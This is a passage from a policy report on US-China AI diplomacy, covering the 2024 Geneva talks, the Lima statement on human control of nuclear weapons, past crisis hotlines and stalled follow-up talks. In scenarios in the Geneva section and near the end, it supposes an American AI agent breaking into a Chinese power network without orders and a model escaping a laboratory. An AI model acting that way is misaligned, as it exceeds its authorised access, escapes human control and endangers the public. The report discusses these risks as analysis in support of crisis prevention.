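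The same analysis gives a more charitable explanation of the Chinese attitude. Most of the Chinese experts its author had met cared mainly about China's right to develop AI and how far US sanctions would go. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had to watermark AI output, check that their training data was legal and pass safety evaluations. The United States had no comparable law and relied mostly on voluntary promises from companies. To someone with this view, the Americans were asking for help with a hypothetical disaster before they had regulated their own industry.

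The Los Angeles Times reports that Remler doubted Chinese claims to have no interest in artificial general intelligence (AI that could do any intellectual task a person can) and to know little of its risks. He pointed out that Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely. If he is right, some of the indifference in Geneva may have been a bargaining position. It is very hard to tell whether a delegation thinks a risk is remote or wants concessions in return for discussing it, and both could have been true of the Chinese delegation.

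Sullivan has also described the meeting more favorably than the four attendees did, though he helped arrange it with Wang Yi and is not a neutral judge. In an essay on AI risk, he concedes that the "extended session" in Geneva had no significant results, but writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. Neither side's readout lists any such areas. In a February 2026 PBS interview, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), he called the meeting a "first session" and compared it to the long series of Cold War nuclear talks.

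His account and the attendees' can both be true. The Chinese could have agreed that some dangers, such as terrorists using AI, deserved study, while finding the idea of a runaway model far-fetched. That is a guess, but it fits the available evidence better than supposing that either account is made up. It is fairly safe to conclude that the Chinese delegation pressed the Americans on export controls and showed much less interest in loss of control than the Americans had hoped. The evidence does not show that it refused to discuss AI risk at all.

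### Was the exchange useful in itself?

Many analysts in 2024 thought the meeting was worthwhile. The Geopolitechs analysis called it a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" as praise, because relations were so tense that a calm discussion of AI was already a success. Manoj Harjani, in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), granted that both countries had set modest goals but thought they had created a precedent for later talks. Chinese state media coverage was similarly positive. Experts told China Daily that the dialogue had established a new platform (Xu and Yang, *Talks open window for cooperation*, 2024). Chinese experts in Global Times called it a positive sign, but insisted that Washington give up its "technological protectionism".

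Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July 2026 that dialogue gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its failures and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was speaking about the new round of talks, but her argument also applies to Geneva. According to attendees, the Americans learned there that China's delegation did not share their main fear and would link safety to chips, which was disappointing but useful to know before the next meeting.

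The value of a first meeting depends heavily on whether a second follows, because a precedent that nobody follows is worth little and information about what Chinese officials thought of AI in May 2024 goes out of date quickly. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, told the Associated Press at the time that the "real verdict" on the talks would be "whether they continue into the future" (quoted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*). By her test, the Geneva meeting had failed by the end of Biden's term, even if the conversation itself was worthwhile.

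According to China-US Focus, Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, said on 6 June that the United States was interested in further dialogue, such as an exchange of information on how the two governments were aligning advanced AI systems with human values. The Chinese had reportedly found a similar subject academic three weeks earlier.

Other observers expected more from unofficial Track 2 dialogues. While the officials met in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close government ties held a deeper, less publicised exchange in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). China-US Focus predicted that such meetings would remain the most productive place to discuss military AI. At earlier meetings, experts had clarified terms, worked through case studies and simulated conflicts involving AI. Xu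 and Sun (2024), in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, called Geneva a "crucial step" but wanted a larger role for people outside government.

Simulating an AI crisis is much better preparation for a real one than exchanging statements of principle, so the experts in Thailand may well have done more useful work than the officials in Geneva. But the experts could not have appointed a duty officer or promised that either government would report anything. The officials were in a better position to start arranging these things, but there is no public sign that they tried.

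### What Geneva offered in an emergency

The Geneva meeting made it slightly clearer whom Washington could call in an AI emergency, but neither government had made Yang or anyone else a point of contact for AI incidents. Suppose an American AI agent had broken into a Chinese power company's network the next day, and Washington wanted to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. Chhabra or Center could have called Yang, whom they now knew. He had just spent a day with officials from the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry, who would need to hear the news. But a call in the middle of the night in Beijing would have relied on luck and goodwill. Knowing Yang would have helped little in an emergency over a stray military drone, because the people who could recall the drone or hold their fire had no known representative in Geneva.

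Neither side had to report the intrusion. The governments had published no notification threshold or list of incidents, and they probably could not have agreed on one that day. The Americans had come to talk about advanced systems getting out of control, which the Chinese reportedly thought was a remote risk. The White House mentioned only one kind of harm, "misuse", and it was accusing China of it.

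There was no duty to report, so there was no deadline for reporting. No further meeting had taken place by the time Biden left office, so if officials had saved the matter for the next one, they would still have been waiting to raise it.

If a warning had somehow reached Beijing, nothing agreed in Geneva would have required anyone to acknowledge it, answer technical questions or hold off from retaliating while the two sides worked out what had happened. Yang could have asked for the agent's technical details, and the Americans could have refused, perhaps saying that their technology protection policies were not up for negotiation.

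## The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi went beyond agreeing to hold talks and agreed on one sentence about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during that year's APEC summit. The meeting lasted about 90 minutes, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, and covered other topics including Taiwan, fentanyl and North Korean troops in Russia. Trump had won the US presidential election eleven days earlier, so both men knew this was probably their last meeting as presidents.

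### The Lima wording

In the White House readout, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, and its only connection to AI is its position between a sentence on the risks of AI and one on AI in the military.

China published two accounts of the meeting. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) includes China's formal readout beside the American one. A foreign ministry spokesperson gave the second account on 17 November, and it is closer to the American text than the formal readout is. It appears in the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

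| Subject | White House readout | Chinese formal readout | Chinese spokesperson's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use them | the same words, but "stressed the need" | the same words, with "affirmed the need" |
| Military AI | consider the risks carefully and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | nothing | consider the risks seriously and take "a prudent and responsible attitude" |
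| Risks of AI in general | address the risks and improve AI safety | nothing; only cooperation and "AI for good and for all" | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| UN resolutions | each side co-sponsored the other's | the same | the same |

Both governments have therefore published the nuclear sentence and the one on military AI, so both can be treated as agreed. But China's formal readout left out Xi's discussion of the dangers of military AI and of AI in general. China's account of the Woodside summit had also left out the dangers of AI.

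The Chinese original differs slightly in tone. In Han and Yang's Xinhua report, the nuclear clause ends a long sentence about AI governance and reads 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "should maintain human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons". Out of context, the clause could also mean "maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", though that reading is a little odd. The foreign ministry's English translation matches the American wording, so the two governments evidently meant the same thing.

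The UN resolutions were less important. The American one, from March 2024, was about safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one, from July, was about helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Both dealt with civilian AI and did not address nuclear weapons. They allowed each president to support a resolution from the other's government, which was rare enough in 2024 to be mentioned in the readouts.

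### Earlier promises by the nuclear powers

The United States had made a broader promise in October 2022. The Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's public account of its nuclear policy, committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain declared, also in 2022, that humans would keep political control of its nuclear weapons, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The United States, Britain and France had already promised nearly the same thing as the October review in a joint paper for that summer's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

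In October 2024, about three weeks before Lima, the Biden administration made its promise a rule for government agencies. A framework issued with the president's national security memorandum on AI prohibited them from removing the human from those actions.

The State Department was still pressing China to say the same in the spring of 2024, but China would not. That September, China attended a conference on military AI in Seoul but did not endorse the closing document. In Lima, a reporter described the document to Sullivan as a deal that ruled out the use of AI in nuclear launches and asked whether Beijing had changed its position.

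Beijing may have objected more to the setting than to the principle of human control. China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months, according to GZERO Media, and in July 2024 it suspended the arms control talks it had begun with the United States. Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, and it would like the United States to make the same pledge. Beijing could easily have seen it as a poor bargain to adopt a formula written by three Western nuclear powers and get nothing on first use in return.

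Chinese leaders probably did not want to keep the option of letting a machine launch missiles. The Communist Party has always insisted on tight political control of the armed forces, especially of nuclear weapons. Its leaders worry about the loyalty of their generals, so they have little reason to hand a launch decision to software.

### How the two sides reached agreement

Almost everything public about the negotiation comes from Sullivan, who briefed reporters in Lima straight after the meeting (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Asked whether China's position had moved, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He left the reporters "to fill in the gaps" and told them to ask the Chinese why Beijing had changed its mind. Reuters asked the Chinese foreign ministry, which did not immediately respond, according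 to the version of the Reuters report published in Dawn.

Sullivan later wrote that the negotiation took more than a year. If so, the two sides were working on the sentence before, during and after the Geneva meeting. Neither government has published drafts or said which officials settled the text, so it is impossible to say whether the Geneva delegations discussed it. However, both readouts from Lima present the agreement as building on a "candid and constructive" dialogue on AI.

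The way the Americans classified the agreement probably helped. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether it counted as arms control, he placed it under nuclear risk reduction and AI safety instead. He said arms control was about how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them, while nuclear risk reduction covered all the practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. China had refused to discuss the size of its fast-growing arsenal, but it could accept the Lima sentence without disclosing any of its warheads.

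He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces", and he thought a basic principle was a good place to start. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. He refused to predict further steps and said it was up to China whether to take any.

### What "the decision to use" covers

A government that believes it is under nuclear attack goes through several steps before it fires back. The people, sensors, computers and communication links that carry out these steps make up its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system. The steps follow roughly the same order everywhere, though the details differ by country and much of the Chinese system is secret. Neither the US nor China has defined "the decision to use", so the last column below is an interpretation based on the phrase's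 ordinary meaning.

| Step | What happens | What AI could do | Does the Lima wording cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors and early warning | Satellites detect the heat of missile engines, and radars track the missiles | Pick launches out of a mass of signals | No |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real, where it came from and where it is going | Combine the data and estimate how likely an attack is | No |
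| Advice to the leader | Commanders describe the situation and the possible responses | Predict damage, rank the options, draft the briefing | Probably not |
| The order | The leader decides whether to launch, and at what | Make the choice, or trigger a launch automatically | Yes |
| Transmission | Staff authenticate the order and send it in code | Encode, route and check messages | Probably not |
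| Release | Crews verify the order and launch | Replace the crew, or retarget missiles in flight | Unclear |

The statement certainly covers only the fourth step. An AI that launched missiles without the leader's order, or changed a leader's "no" into a "yes", would break the promise. But either country could let AI run its early-warning network, calculate the odds that an attack is real and recommend a response, and its officials could still accurately tell the other side that a human made the decision.

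The American promise of 2022 is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers "informing" and "executing" a decision. Informing includes warning, assessment and advice, and executing includes transmission and release. The promise requires human involvement in these steps but still allows AI in them, and American commanders have said openly that they want AI to help sort warning data. The Lima sentence contains neither word, so it does not require human involvement in those steps.

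The fourth step also has a gap. A leader could decide in peacetime that missiles should launch automatically under certain conditions, such as the destruction of the capital and the failure of all communications. The Soviet Union built a system of roughly this kind, called Perimeter, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. If an AI checked the conditions and no officer remained, the sentence does not settle whether a human had controlled the decision. A lawyer for that government could argue that the leader had made it in advance, though most people would probably feel that this defeats the purpose.

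Narrower wording is easier to agree on. A promise that covered early warning would have led to questions about what software each side already uses for it, and neither military would have wanted to answer them.

### A false alarm with a human in charge

The statement leaves a lot out. In a hypothetical case, both countries keep to it exactly, but one uses an AI system to read its satellite and radar data, and tension over Taiwan is already high. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take much less.

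- Minute 0: the system misreads sunlight on high cloud, together with some faulty radar returns, as 30 missiles.
- Minute 2: it reports an attack with 97 per cent confidence. The duty officers have seen it perform perfectly in hundreds of exercises, and they pass the report on.
- Minute 6: an AI planning tool produces three possible responses and recommends the second. A general reads them to the leader over a secure line.
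- Minute 10: the leader asks whether the attack is certain. The general looks at the same screen and says that it is.
- Minute 12: the leader orders the second option, and crews begin to carry it out.

In this scenario, a nuclear war has begun even though there was no attack. A human still controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons, because the leader was awake, understood the question and was free to refuse. The mistake happened in the first two steps, which the Lima statement does not cover.

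In the closest real case, on the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov doubted the report because five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike, he did not entirely trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. An AI that merges satellite and radar data into one figure could remove that last reason for doubt, because the officer would have no separate radar reading to check.

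Petrov also had a few minutes to think, and so, according to CNN, did the American analyst who stopped the boarding of a Chinese cargo ship in 2026 by rereading a chatbot's report. Human control is much less useful if the human has neither time nor independent information. A better rule for this danger would cover warning systems. It could, for example, require two separate kinds of sensor to agree, and people to check each one, before anyone wakes the leader.

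It would also help if the leader could ask the other government what was happening. A government that had launched missiles would lie, so its answer could not be decisive. But a prompt denial that explained what the satellites might have seen could at least delay a decision to retaliate. The Lima statement does not provide for such a call.

### A political promise

The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty. The two presidents signed nothing, and no legislature approved it. The governments issued no joint document, but published separate texts with matching sentences. The leaders affirmed a "need" to maintain human control, which on a strict reading falls short of promising to do it.

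Neither side can check that the other complies. Governments used satellite photographs of missile silos and submarine bases to count each other's weapons under arms control treaties, but photographs cannot show whether an officer or a program authorises a launch. Inspectors would need access to the software and wiring of a country's nuclear command system, which is among its most closely guarded secrets, and the country could still change the code after they left.

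The statement also sets out no emergency procedure and names no office on either side. It does not require either country to notify the other if its warning system produces a false alarm or if it loses control of software connected to its nuclear forces. The two presidents did not promise to consult each other about AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Both Lima readouts contain general language about keeping lines of communication open, and the White House readout calls for continued use of military channels, but this language is not specific to AI or to nuclear accidents.

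Future leaders are free to ignore the statement. A reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI. "No, obviously not," he said, explaining that an incoming administration does not give such assurances about anything.

### Was it a low bar?

Paul Scharre had called human control of nuclear weapons a low bar before the Geneva meeting, and that seems right. Sullivan said that neither country was about to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to AI. The United States had adopted a stricter policy two years earlier, and China's leaders had their own reasons to keep the decision for themselves. The promise therefore required very little of either country. It probably did not stop either from doing anything it had planned, and so probably did little to reduce the danger.

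The best reply is that the statement may have been new for China. Sullivan said that the two countries had never made it before, and DW reported the same. The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report, went further and reported that China had never made the statement at all before then. If so, Beijing accepted in Lima a principle it had declined to endorse for at least a year. GZERO Media called this "a big victory" for Biden.

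A public promise can also help people inside a government. A Chinese officer or engineer who thinks a proposed system gives too much authority to software can now cite Xi's words against it. Outsiders would not see this happen, and there is no evidence that it has. But this benefit is more plausible in China than in most countries, because Chinese officials pay very close attention to what the top leader has said.

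Both arguments can be right. China changed its position, but the new position was easy to hold. The statement would have been much more valuable with a second step, such as an agreement that people must check any AI-generated warning, or that the two sides will tell each other about false alarms. Sullivan described the sentence as a foundation, which is useful only if later agreements build on it. Lima is only weak evidence of whether China would accept the next step, because that step would require China to give something up.

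### The statement after Biden

The annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This covers the steps after the president's decision, which the Lima wording leaves open, but a statement of policy is weaker than a ban. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others had proposed to forbid federal spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon outside meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass their bill.

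In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Several nuclear-armed states voted against it, including the United States. Nuclear-armed states tend to resist UN texts on how they should run their arsenals, even when they agree with much of the content, so the vote does not mean that Washington had given up on human control. It does suggest that the American government preferred to commit to it in its own words and in forums of its choosing.

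Trump and Xi do not appear to have repeated the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons when they agreed on a new AI dialogue in September 2026. The two governments' passages on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, cover risks, benefits and incidents but do not mention nuclear weapons.

The nearest thing to a reaffirmation came after the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller version of Bessent's remarks, including that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Because a nuclear launch is a major military action, an agreement in these terms would include the Lima commitment and go well beyond it. But only the American side has described the agreement this way, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military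 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how it would work.

Later that day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first three-way meeting between the leaders of the countries with the most nuclear weapons. It would have been a natural occasion to repeat the statement and ask Russia to join, but Trump and Xi did not do so in public. The text the three leaders issued, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern UN reform, petroleum and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention AI or human control, although Hilotin (2026), in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, wrote that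 the three had also pledged closer cooperation on AI.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022. The promise of a three-way dialogue is newer and could turn out to be more useful. The day before the meeting, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) said that a commitment by the leaders with "clear directives" to begin such dialogues would be significant. The leaders made the commitment but, as Hilotin points out, gave no deadline or format for the talks and did not say who would attend. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained talks.

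Human control would be one of the easier subjects for that dialogue. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a new one that includes China. According to AP, China has little reason to accept limits, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. Xi's remarks at the summit were instead about preventing nuclear war and preserving strategic stability. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) quotes them from Xinhua. A joint promise on human control would be consistent with those remarks and would not require any of the three countries to give up warheads. Russia, which had no part in the Lima statement, would still have to agree.

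## How earlier US–China hotlines have worked in practice

Before the AI channel of 2026, the United States and China had set up three hotlines and a series of meetings between officers to discuss dangerous incidents. In a crisis, China has usually answered late or not at all.

### The four links

| Link | Who is at each end | How they make contact | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' telephone link (1998) | The US president and China's top leader | One side asks for a call and the other has to accept | Anything urgent |
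| Defense Telephone Link (2008) | The US defense secretary and China's defence minister, or officers named in their place | A written request and a written reply, then a secure voice or video call | Military crises and notice of major military activities |
| Cyber hotline (agreed 2015, launched 2016) | The US Departments of Justice and Homeland Security; China's Ministry of Public Security | Under a work plan from June 2016 | Cybercrime and related issues |
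| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, or MMCA (1998) | Delegations led by an admiral or general | Annual meetings, working groups and special meetings, all by mutual consent | Safety of ships and aircraft |

Bill Clinton announced the leaders' hotline in 1997, saying it would make it "easier to confer at a moment's notice", according to a transcript kept by the USC U.S.-China Institute. The two governments signed the agreement in April 1998. The next month, Clinton used the hotline to talk to Chinese President Jiang Zemin for 40 minutes about South Asia, where India had just tested nuclear weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton to China* (1998).

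The Defense Telephone Link took longer to arrange. Patterson, in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*, reported that the two sides agreed on it in February 2008 after years of talks. On the first call, Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated his counterpart on a promotion. Unlike Gates, China's defence minister commands no forces and mainly handles foreign contacts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2014). He would have had to refer a request to turn a ship round to someone else.

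The Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice only for routine calls. Under the Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex that both sides accepted, either side can request a call without notice during a crisis. The other side has 24 hours to answer yes or no in writing, and the two should complete the call "preferably within 48 hours" of the request. The whole procedure is voluntary. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that the link may be too slow for AI because it requires 48 hours' notice. The paper is wrong about the rule for crisis calls, but its estimate of the delay is roughly right because China could wait two days to talk and still be within the agreement.

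The annex sensibly allows either side to propose a substitute if the requested official is unavailable, and allows them to use an ordinary telephone if the secure link fails. The request procedure is less suited to an emergency, because the request must name both speakers, give the reason for the call, and propose a time and an alternative.

David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, described how Chinese staff handled calls (Knickmeyer, 2023, *'It just rang'*). They answered test calls and thanked Americans who rang with holiday greetings. If the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and call back, but then, he said, "Nothing would happen."

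The two governments decided to create the cyber hotline in December 2015, at the first session of a dialogue on cybercrime. According to The Diplomat's *China US Talks on Cybercrime* (2016), they settled its scope and procedures in June 2016 and planned to test it before September. CyberScoop reported its launch in December 2016. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it in an emergency, and it is unclear whether it still works. This is discouraging because, of the four hotlines, the one for computer intrusions is the closest to a line for AI incidents.

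The MMCA was designed for scheduled meetings, not urgent calls. Under the Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), officers meet for two or three days a year to discuss subjects such as how ships should communicate when they encounter each other. They keep the details confidential and sign a summary.

### Belgrade, 1999

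In May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that it was a mistake and ask for help with the crowds that had trapped the US ambassador inside the embassy in Beijing. The White House tried to arrange a call without success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). Jiang did speak with Boris Yeltsin that Monday, over the Beijing–Moscow hotline.

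Jiang took a call from Clinton on 14 May, about a week after the bombing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). Two months later they spoke for half an hour about Taiwan, whose president had just infuriated Beijing. Jiang had good reason to want this conversation, because the White House had already restated its support for the "one China" policy.

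### Hainan, 2001

The best-documented case is the collision between a Chinese fighter and an EP-3, a US Navy surveillance plane, on Sunday 1 April 2001. The timeline below, in Beijing time, combines the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) with the recollections of people on both sides.

- 09:07: the aircraft collide about 65 miles from Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot is lost.
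- 09:33: the damaged EP-3 lands at a Chinese military airfield on Hainan. Its 24 crew send word that they are "okay", and then contact stops.
- Later that morning: the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, hears of the collision and starts calling the foreign ministry, which does not take his calls.
- About 15:00: the US Pacific Command posts a short account on its website.
- 19:00 or 21:00: Zhou Wenzhong, an assistant foreign minister, receives Prueher.
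- About 22:00: China announces the collision.

American accounts differ on the time of the meeting. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official, put it at seven o'clock in ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). Prueher remembers an urgent summons at about nine, in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* (2026). By these accounts, China's silence lasted ten to twelve hours. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another "Hotline" with China Isn't the Answer*, write that China answered no calls for 24 hours, which fits neither account.

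The meeting was the first substantive contact, but barely so. Zhou accused the Americans of ramming the fighter and demanded an apology. Prueher, a former naval aviator, replied that a slow plane cannot overtake a fast one. They did exchange some facts about the aircraft's speed and direction. American officials first saw the crew around midnight on 3 April, almost 63 hours after the collision. The foreign ministry had promised them access a day earlier, but the officers on Hainan had refused it.

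Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, wrote that she finally reached her Chinese counterpart in Argentina by having a phone taken to him at a barbecue. Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital* places this call at the end of the first 12 hours of silence. The call probably happened days later, because Jiang did not leave for his Latin American tour until 4 April.

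Much of the first day's delay seems to have been due to disorganisation. Johnson later heard that most senior leaders were out of Beijing planting trees for Arbor Day, and the foreign ministry apparently had no 24-hour duty centre. The foreign minister was changing planes in Nice. Years afterwards, at a seminar in Beijing, Dennis Blair, who led the US Pacific Command, learned that officials on Hainan had sent the capital five different reports of what had happened. Chinese participants told him they hadn't worked out what to do.

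### Taiwan and the balloon

Disorganisation is a poor explanation for the two later cases. At the same seminar, the Chinese had proudly presented a new system for managing crises, and by 2022 the secure link between the two defence ministries was 14 years old.

When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin nor General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, could reach his Chinese counterpart, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Karson and Koh note that the Defense Telephone Link was not among the military contacts China suspended in protest.

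In February 2023, within hours of the US Air Force shooting down a Chinese balloon, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin requested a call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. The request got through, but Wei turned it down. His ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

The link worked at least once, in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that Trump might start a military crisis before the US election. Milley used it to assure his counterpart that this would not happen. Track 2 contacts had already told the Pentagon about these fears, so Milley knew what to say.

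### Why Beijing does not pick up

One explanation is that Chinese leaders think crisis links reward bad behaviour. In their view, the danger comes from American ships and aircraft operating close to China, and the obvious way to prevent accidents is for the Americans to stay away. A hotline that stops a collision from becoming a war makes those operations safer, so Washington has less reason to end them. Freeman and McFarland compare this to giving "seatbelts for speeders".

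The argument is coherent, but the aftermath of the Hainan collision is evidence against it. The Americans had just learned that they could not rely on reaching anybody in Beijing, but this did not keep them away. According to Blair, they halted their surveillance flights for a couple of months and then resumed them with fighters nearby. The Chinese pilots became more careful. This is only one case, so it can't settle the matter.

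Another cause is the way China's leaders make decisions. Morris and Marcrum write that senior officers may speak to a foreign military in a crisis only after civilian party leaders have approved what they will say. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who talked to Americans without approval could be accused of foreign influence, and that agreeing on a response may take days. In 2001, Prueher likewise thought his Chinese hosts wanted "a pretty good game plan" before they talked to anyone.

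Chinese testimony supports this. In his memoir *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang 2009), Tang Jiaxuan, the foreign minister who was stuck in Nice, writes that Zhou met Prueher "according to the Central arrangements", meaning on instructions from the party leadership. Jiang put Hu Jintao, then his deputy, in charge before leaving for Latin America on 4 April, but Johnson recalled that the process "virtually stopped" while Jiang was away.

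China also uses contact itself as a bargaining tool, as Huang and colleagues pointed out after Woodside. The Congressional Research Service had described the practice in 2014, and Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, complained about it after the balloon incident. The United States also withholds contact, though less often. It cancelled Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to China the weekend of the balloon incident.

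Slow decision-making probably explains most of the first day's delay after the Hainan collision. It cannot explain why Jiang talked to Yeltsin before Clinton in 1999, or why Wei refused a call in 2023. In both cases, the Chinese government seems to have refused contact deliberately because it thought it had been wronged. In 2020 it took a call because it was frightened and wanted reassurance.

### The case for regular meetings

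Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the MMCA in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, where they argue that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if it is regular, narrow in scope and useful to both. The agreement is 28 years old, and officers met under it in Honolulu in November 2025 and again in May 2026. China's navy called the May talks "candid and constructive" (Jiang, 2026, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*).

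Politics has disrupted the meetings, however. After a session in December 2021, the working group did not meet again until after the two governments restored military contacts in late 2023, according to VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*. The gap of more than two years included both the Pelosi visit and the balloon. The MMCA has lasted in the sense that both sides keep returning to it after disputes ease.

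There is much less evidence that it helps during a quarrel. The agreement was three years old when the aircraft collided near Hainan, and it allowed special meetings on specific concerns. But on 5 April, four days into the crisis, Pentagon officials were still saying only that it might provide a basis for discussing the collision. The talks have not produced firm rules either. In October 2025 Kurt Campbell, who helped run Asia policy under Biden, wrote that China had resisted "even basic rules of the road", according to The Watch, a US military journal.

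Regular meetings may still be worth having for other reasons. Officers who have met know whom to ask for, and they can discuss near misses before a collision happens. The MMCA may have survived partly because little depends on any one meeting, an advantage that an emergency line would not have.

### What this predicts for a line on AI

If an AI line follows the same pattern, Chinese staff will answer test calls and accept routine notices, but a serious warning will reach a duty officer who is not allowed to discuss it. The first real reply will take half a day or more, which would be far too slow for the runaway model Ruhl describes. It will take even longer if the top leader is travelling or several agencies send up conflicting reports. Conflicting reports are quite likely with AI, since the company affected, the internet regulator, the police and the army might each have a different version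 of events.

How well the line worked would also depend heavily on whom Beijing blamed. If a model escaped from a laboratory in a third country, the case would resemble India's nuclear tests in 1998, when neither side had wronged the other, and the line might work well. An American AI agent inside a Chinese power company's network would be more like the Belgrade bombing, because the Americans would be calling to explain a mistake to people who were angry and didn't believe them. An American military drone that strayed off the Chinese coast would be harder still, because Beijing objects to its being there at all.

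Calls on the line could also go unanswered because of a dispute unrelated to AI, such as another visit to Taiwan. A warning that needs no reply is more likely to succeed than a conversation, because an official can receive a message without permission to answer it.

These predictions rest on a handful of cases, mostly described by Americans, and in each of the crises the Americans were the ones trying to call. No comparable record shows how Beijing would use a line if a Chinese model were out of control, or how quickly Washington would answer.

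## Why no second round and no AI line followed before 2026

Neither government announced that the AI talks had ended. Three and a half months after Geneva, China agreed to a second round, but the two sides never held it. They agreed to restart the talks in May 2026, two years after Geneva and under a different US president.

### A second round "at an appropriate time"

On 17 July 2024 China put off separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, which the two countries had held once, in November 2023. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, blamed American arms sales to Taiwan and said China would discuss arms control only if Washington respected its "core interests". In June alone, the US government had announced a possible sale of $300 million in parts for F-16 fighters and approved the sale of $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, which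 circle over an area before they attack (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

According to VOA, State Department spokesperson Matthew Miller complained that China had "chosen to follow Russia's lead" in refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. But Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) pointed to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial meetings between the two countries' arms control experts.

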